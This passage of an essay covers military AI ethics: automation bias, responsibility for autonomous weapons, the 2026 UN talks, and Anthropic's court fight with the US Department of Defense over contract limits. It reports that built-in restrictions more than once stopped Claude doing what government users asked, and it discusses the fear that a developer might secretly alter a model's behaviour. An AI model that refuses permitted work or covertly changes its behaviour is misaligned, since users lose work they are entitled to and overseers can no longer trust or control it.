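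Neither experiment used trained officers, and nobody's life depended on the result. Training may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew the most were less likely to.

Experience in war suggests that training can also make the problem worse. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The system had mistaken the jet for a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

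A military can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security services project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether staff notice them. A military could likewise add known wrong targets to the list, while blocking any attack on them. If reviewers approve 60 out of 100 of these, they will probably let through about 86 of the 144 real mistakes in the example. The share of planted targets that reviewers reject is a better test of human control than whether a person's name appears on the approval.

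### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no amount of testing makes a truly autonomous weapon acceptable. He imagined an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI acts for its own reasons, and no human ordered the attack or made a mistake that led to it.

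Sparrow considered who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and the machine may have learned a great deal since it left them. The commander sent the machine out but did not choose its target. The machine did choose the target, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, so it is wrong to use a weapon if no one can.

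This is a version of the responsibility gap with a much stronger conclusion. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, but an army can decline to use them.

The usual reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they don't fully understand. An artillery officer may not know how a fuse works and can't say exactly where a shell will land, but we hold her responsible for firing it into a crowded street. Himmelreich made the related point that a commander exercises control over an autonomous weapon by deciding whether to launch it at all. Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery. He accepted that an officer takes responsibility for shells that go astray, but thought it becomes less fair to hold her responsible as a weapon makes more of its own choices.

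The artillery officer can answer for the shell because she knows enough about what it will do. Tests have shown how far shells usually land from the target and how many fail to explode, and those figures hold fairly well from one battle to the next. For a weapon that recognises targets, she would need to know how often it mistakes a civilian for a soldier in the place where she means to use it. If she has reliable figures, the reply to Sparrow succeeds. If she has none and launches the weapon anyway, she is still responsible, because she knowingly took a risk she could not judge. Sparrow's argument therefore gives commanders a strong reason to refuse weapons whose mistakes they cannot predict, though it does not show that nobody would be responsible for those mistakes.

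It may still be hard to punish anyone. The International Criminal Court usually requires proof that a person meant to commit a crime or knew that it would happen, and an officer who carelessly trusts a machine may have done neither. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system he had little power to control. An officer with 20 seconds for each target could easily become one, while the people who set the pace and supplied the software escape notice.

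### Could machines kill fewer people by mistake?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think these weapons could save civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot doesn't panic, seek revenge or need to shoot first to protect itself. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

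People also see what they expect to see. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, believing they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. A machine acting on the recorded data might not have fired.

If a machine would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do, as Arkin claims, an army that refuses to use it needs a good reason. But no public evidence compares machines with soldiers in real battles. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 representative trials without a mistake. Even then, an enemy can change its vehicles, clothing or tactics after the tests, which was one of Parnas's objections to the missile shield. Every copy of a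 weapon also shares its flaws, whereas one soldier who fires out of fear usually does not cause a thousand others to fire.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If officers choose 100 targets a week and get 10% wrong, they cause 10 wrongful attacks. A machine that gets 5% wrong but finds 1,000 targets a week causes 50. Any comparison of the machine with the officers therefore has to include how many more attacks an army will carry out because the machine makes them easy.

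### Schwarz's objection

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks discussions of "responsible" military AI give too little attention to this kind of effect. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in September 2026, she objected that these discussions focus on making systems comply with the law, although lawful conduct can still be wrong. She would ask first whether what we are doing now is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

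Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She holds that being responsible means answering to other people, including those whom an attack harms, and treating them as human beings rather than data points. An officer who opens a file, sees a score and approves a strike may follow every rule without ever considering that she owes the person in the file an answer.

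Her criticism applies well to the table of review times. An army could follow the table by hiring 30 reviewers, keep excellent records, and attack far more people than it would have without the software. Each approval might be lawful while the war became much more destructive. But her question is harder to turn into a rule than the questions she criticises. Investigators can check whether an officer had ten minutes and the right evidence, while experts may disagree for years about whether a technology made wars more frequent. The legal requirements are still worth enforcing, and governments could publish how many attacks an AI system recommended and how many people those attacks killed.

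### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A week earlier, Peru's ambassador had proposed that members of the convention start negotiating a treaty and finish a draft by 2028.

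Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers stopped the convention's review conference in Geneva from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "international instrument". The members will decide whether it will be binding only after it has been drafted.

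The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts now have to produce a text, but any member can still block it from becoming law under the convention. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counts 98 states as in favour of a binding agreement or open to one. These states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

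The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A binding treaty limited to these weapons would still not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer has only seconds to check them.

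## May a developer limit what an army does with its AI?

Governments may need years to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. An AI company can try to set limits sooner by writing them into its contract with an army. Anthropic did so with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 the company refused to drop two of those limits, and the department tried to bar it from military work.

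### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

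Anthropic let the military use its AI for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department worked under those terms for about two years, and cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, then gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin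 later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei answered in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close here".

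Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if they took full effect. Its refusal also won it customers. Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that after the department's decision, Claude overtook ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time.

### Reliability and rights

Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In an email to the department on 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. In his February statement, he wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and said he had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

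Amodei's main worry about surveillance was that the models would be good at it. Agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, but few people have had time to read them. If an analyst needed an hour to assemble one person's file, covering 340 million Americans once would take 340 million hours, a year's work for about 170,000 analysts. AI removes that obstacle, and Amodei argued that existing law was not written for this.

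Professional duty supports the limit on weapons more strongly. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, has seen it fail in ways a customer hasn't seen, and knows that the customer relies on what the company says. If Anthropic believed Claude was unfit to choose targets and kept quiet, it would share the blame for any deaths that resulted. So it at least had a duty to warn the department.

Whether it should also refuse depends on the evidence. Anthropic is not known to have published figures on how often Claude would mistake a civilian for a soldier, and it may not have the battlefield data to produce them. This weakens its argument, but it is a larger problem for anyone who wants to use Claude this way, because they have no such figures either. A limit based on unreliability should end when tests show the model is reliable enough. Anthropic could have strengthened its position by saying which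 results would change its mind.

Knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority over how closely a state may watch its citizens. Bridgman would have left that to society's institutions, and an engineer has one vote like everyone else. But engineers learn earlier than legislators what has become possible, so they have a duty to tell them. Under the ACM code, members should also respect privacy. Part of Anthropic's objection was technical, because the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The main objection would stand even if Claude worked perfectly. It rests on the right to refuse work one thinks is wrong, which Wiener used when he withheld his paper from the missile builders. Anyone has that right, regardless of expertise, but the customer is free to go elsewhere.

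### The case for the government

The department objected to a company having the final word on how the military uses its AI. This argument does not depend on any plan to spy on Americans, and the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot vote out a supplier's chief executive. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander's options would depend on which company's model the military was using. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if a company that opposed aid to Ukraine forbade the military to use its model to plan that aid.

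Contract limits are also hard to apply in battle. Lawyers may disagree about whether letting drones hunt scattered tanks one by one counts as autonomous warfare, and the commander cannot wait for the supplier's opinion. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer was still a bad one, because someone under attack has no time to negotiate.

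An incident in January increased the department's distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to that use. But Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working.

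Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its AI, because he argues that this creates uncertainty in operations.

The department is right that an army should not depend on a tool that its maker might shut off during an operation. The usual remedy is to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The concern is a weaker reason to make legality the only limit, because the department writes some of the rules itself. It can revise its directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress, so a supplier that accepts any lawful use also accepts uses that become lawful later. Elected officials' authority to decide what the army does doesn't oblige every company to help.

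### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and different courts reviewed the two decisions.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
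| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Congress had aimed § 3252 at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The department first argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do the same if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

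Lin therefore found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company, and blocked most of the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Government lawyers had already given up the widest version of the ban, accepting that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

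Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They read the 2018 law as covering harm to a system regardless of the supplier's intent. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot access a model already running, but it shapes each new version in training, and the military cannot use the old one indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

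The majority had some evidence for this. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such incident in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for national security work, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

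Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception. Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. She warned that its replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same label.

The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement. A supplier can endanger an operation without being an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Michael's memo supports both accounts, since he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin's account is more convincing, because a newspaper interview does not make a model more likely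 to fail, even if a commander may learn something about how a supplier will behave from a refused contract term.

The judges also drew different conclusions from nobody fully understanding these models. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas called it unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier in this respect than other such models. Anthropic's own reason for not letting Claude choose targets is similar to Katsas and Rao's concern. If unpredictability justifies removing Claude from military systems, it also counts against any model that replaces Claude.

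On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians support the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as is known, the court has not decided on the petition and the parties have not settled.

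Neither court ruled that Anthropic had to sell Claude for uses it opposed. Both accepted that the company may speak publicly about AI safety, so a developer can still warn that its model is unfit for a task. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer takes a much greater risk if it writes that warning into a contract and refuses to remove it.

### OpenAI's terms and the reaction of its staff

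Late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, but the contract wording it published allowed all lawful purposes, as xAI had already agreed to do. The contract barred the model from directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Department policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause adds little by itself. OpenAI's decision to run its models only in the cloud is a firmer limit.

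Critics objected that the surveillance terms mostly restated existing law. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company announced changes. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The text also covered personal data bought from companies and required a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. This was a real improvement, because purchased data was one of Amodei's main concerns. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap if a model gathers more about Americans than its user intended.

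Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She complained mainly that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the safeguards, and did not oppose all military work. OpenAI had announced the new surveillance terms several days before she resigned, so her resignation cannot have caused them. Public criticism and pressure from other staff are more likely causes.

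In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking their leaders to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Some of them then supported Anthropic in court. Lin cited a brief in which 38 people working on AI warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers were competing for the same military work. Because they had little to gain from helping a rival, their support is better evidence of a view shared across the field than any company's statement.

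### Google's retreat from Project Maven

Employees had more success at Google in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

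Other companies took on Google's work on Project Maven, and Palantir later built the project's central software. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. By the end of that year the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to its staff. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, but it reportedly signed an agreement letting the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. The agreement is said to state that the model is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful decisions.

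Google's staff kept their company out of one project for some years, so they did not have to take part in work they thought was wrong. But the work continued, and Google could drop its promise at any time. Anthropic tried the harder approach of staying in military work while excluding two uses. This could have affected what the military did, but only if the department accepted the terms and kept to them.

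### After delivery to a classified network

Anthropic would have had trouble finding out whether the department obeyed the two prohibitions. The department uses Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, and Anthropic's part ends when it delivers the model. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see what users type, change the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The prohibitions were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets for an unsupervised drone, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a contractor or a newspaper.

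A developer therefore has to meet most of its obligations before delivery. It can test the model on the kinds of tasks the military intends it for, describe how it fails, and list everything it has trained the model to refuse. The list matters because the department told Lin's court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance. No evidence shows that Anthropic did so. A developer that did would endanger soldiers who could not know that their software would fail.

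Defenders of testing and monitoring assume that someone watches the system in use. On a classified network, only the military can do that or carry out the frequent reassessment that the ACM code calls for. The department and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude Gov before they approve it. A developer could ask for more than a promise of good conduct, such as regular reports on failures that reveal no operations. If the department refuses, a developer that cannot predict the risks of a use has good reason not to supply the model for it.

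OpenAI says it has kept more control. Its models run in the cloud with its own safety filters, and some of its staff have security clearance to help oversee their use. This should let it catch some forbidden uses, but it also gives OpenAI more of the power the department said it feared from Anthropic. A developer that can block a request in the middle of an operation cannot assure a commander that it never will.

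The two sides could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance what the model will refuse, testing those refusals together, and using the same version throughout an operation. An officer inside the military would have the power to stop it. If the developer later learned that the department had used the model in a way it had warned against, the developer could still decline to supply the next version.
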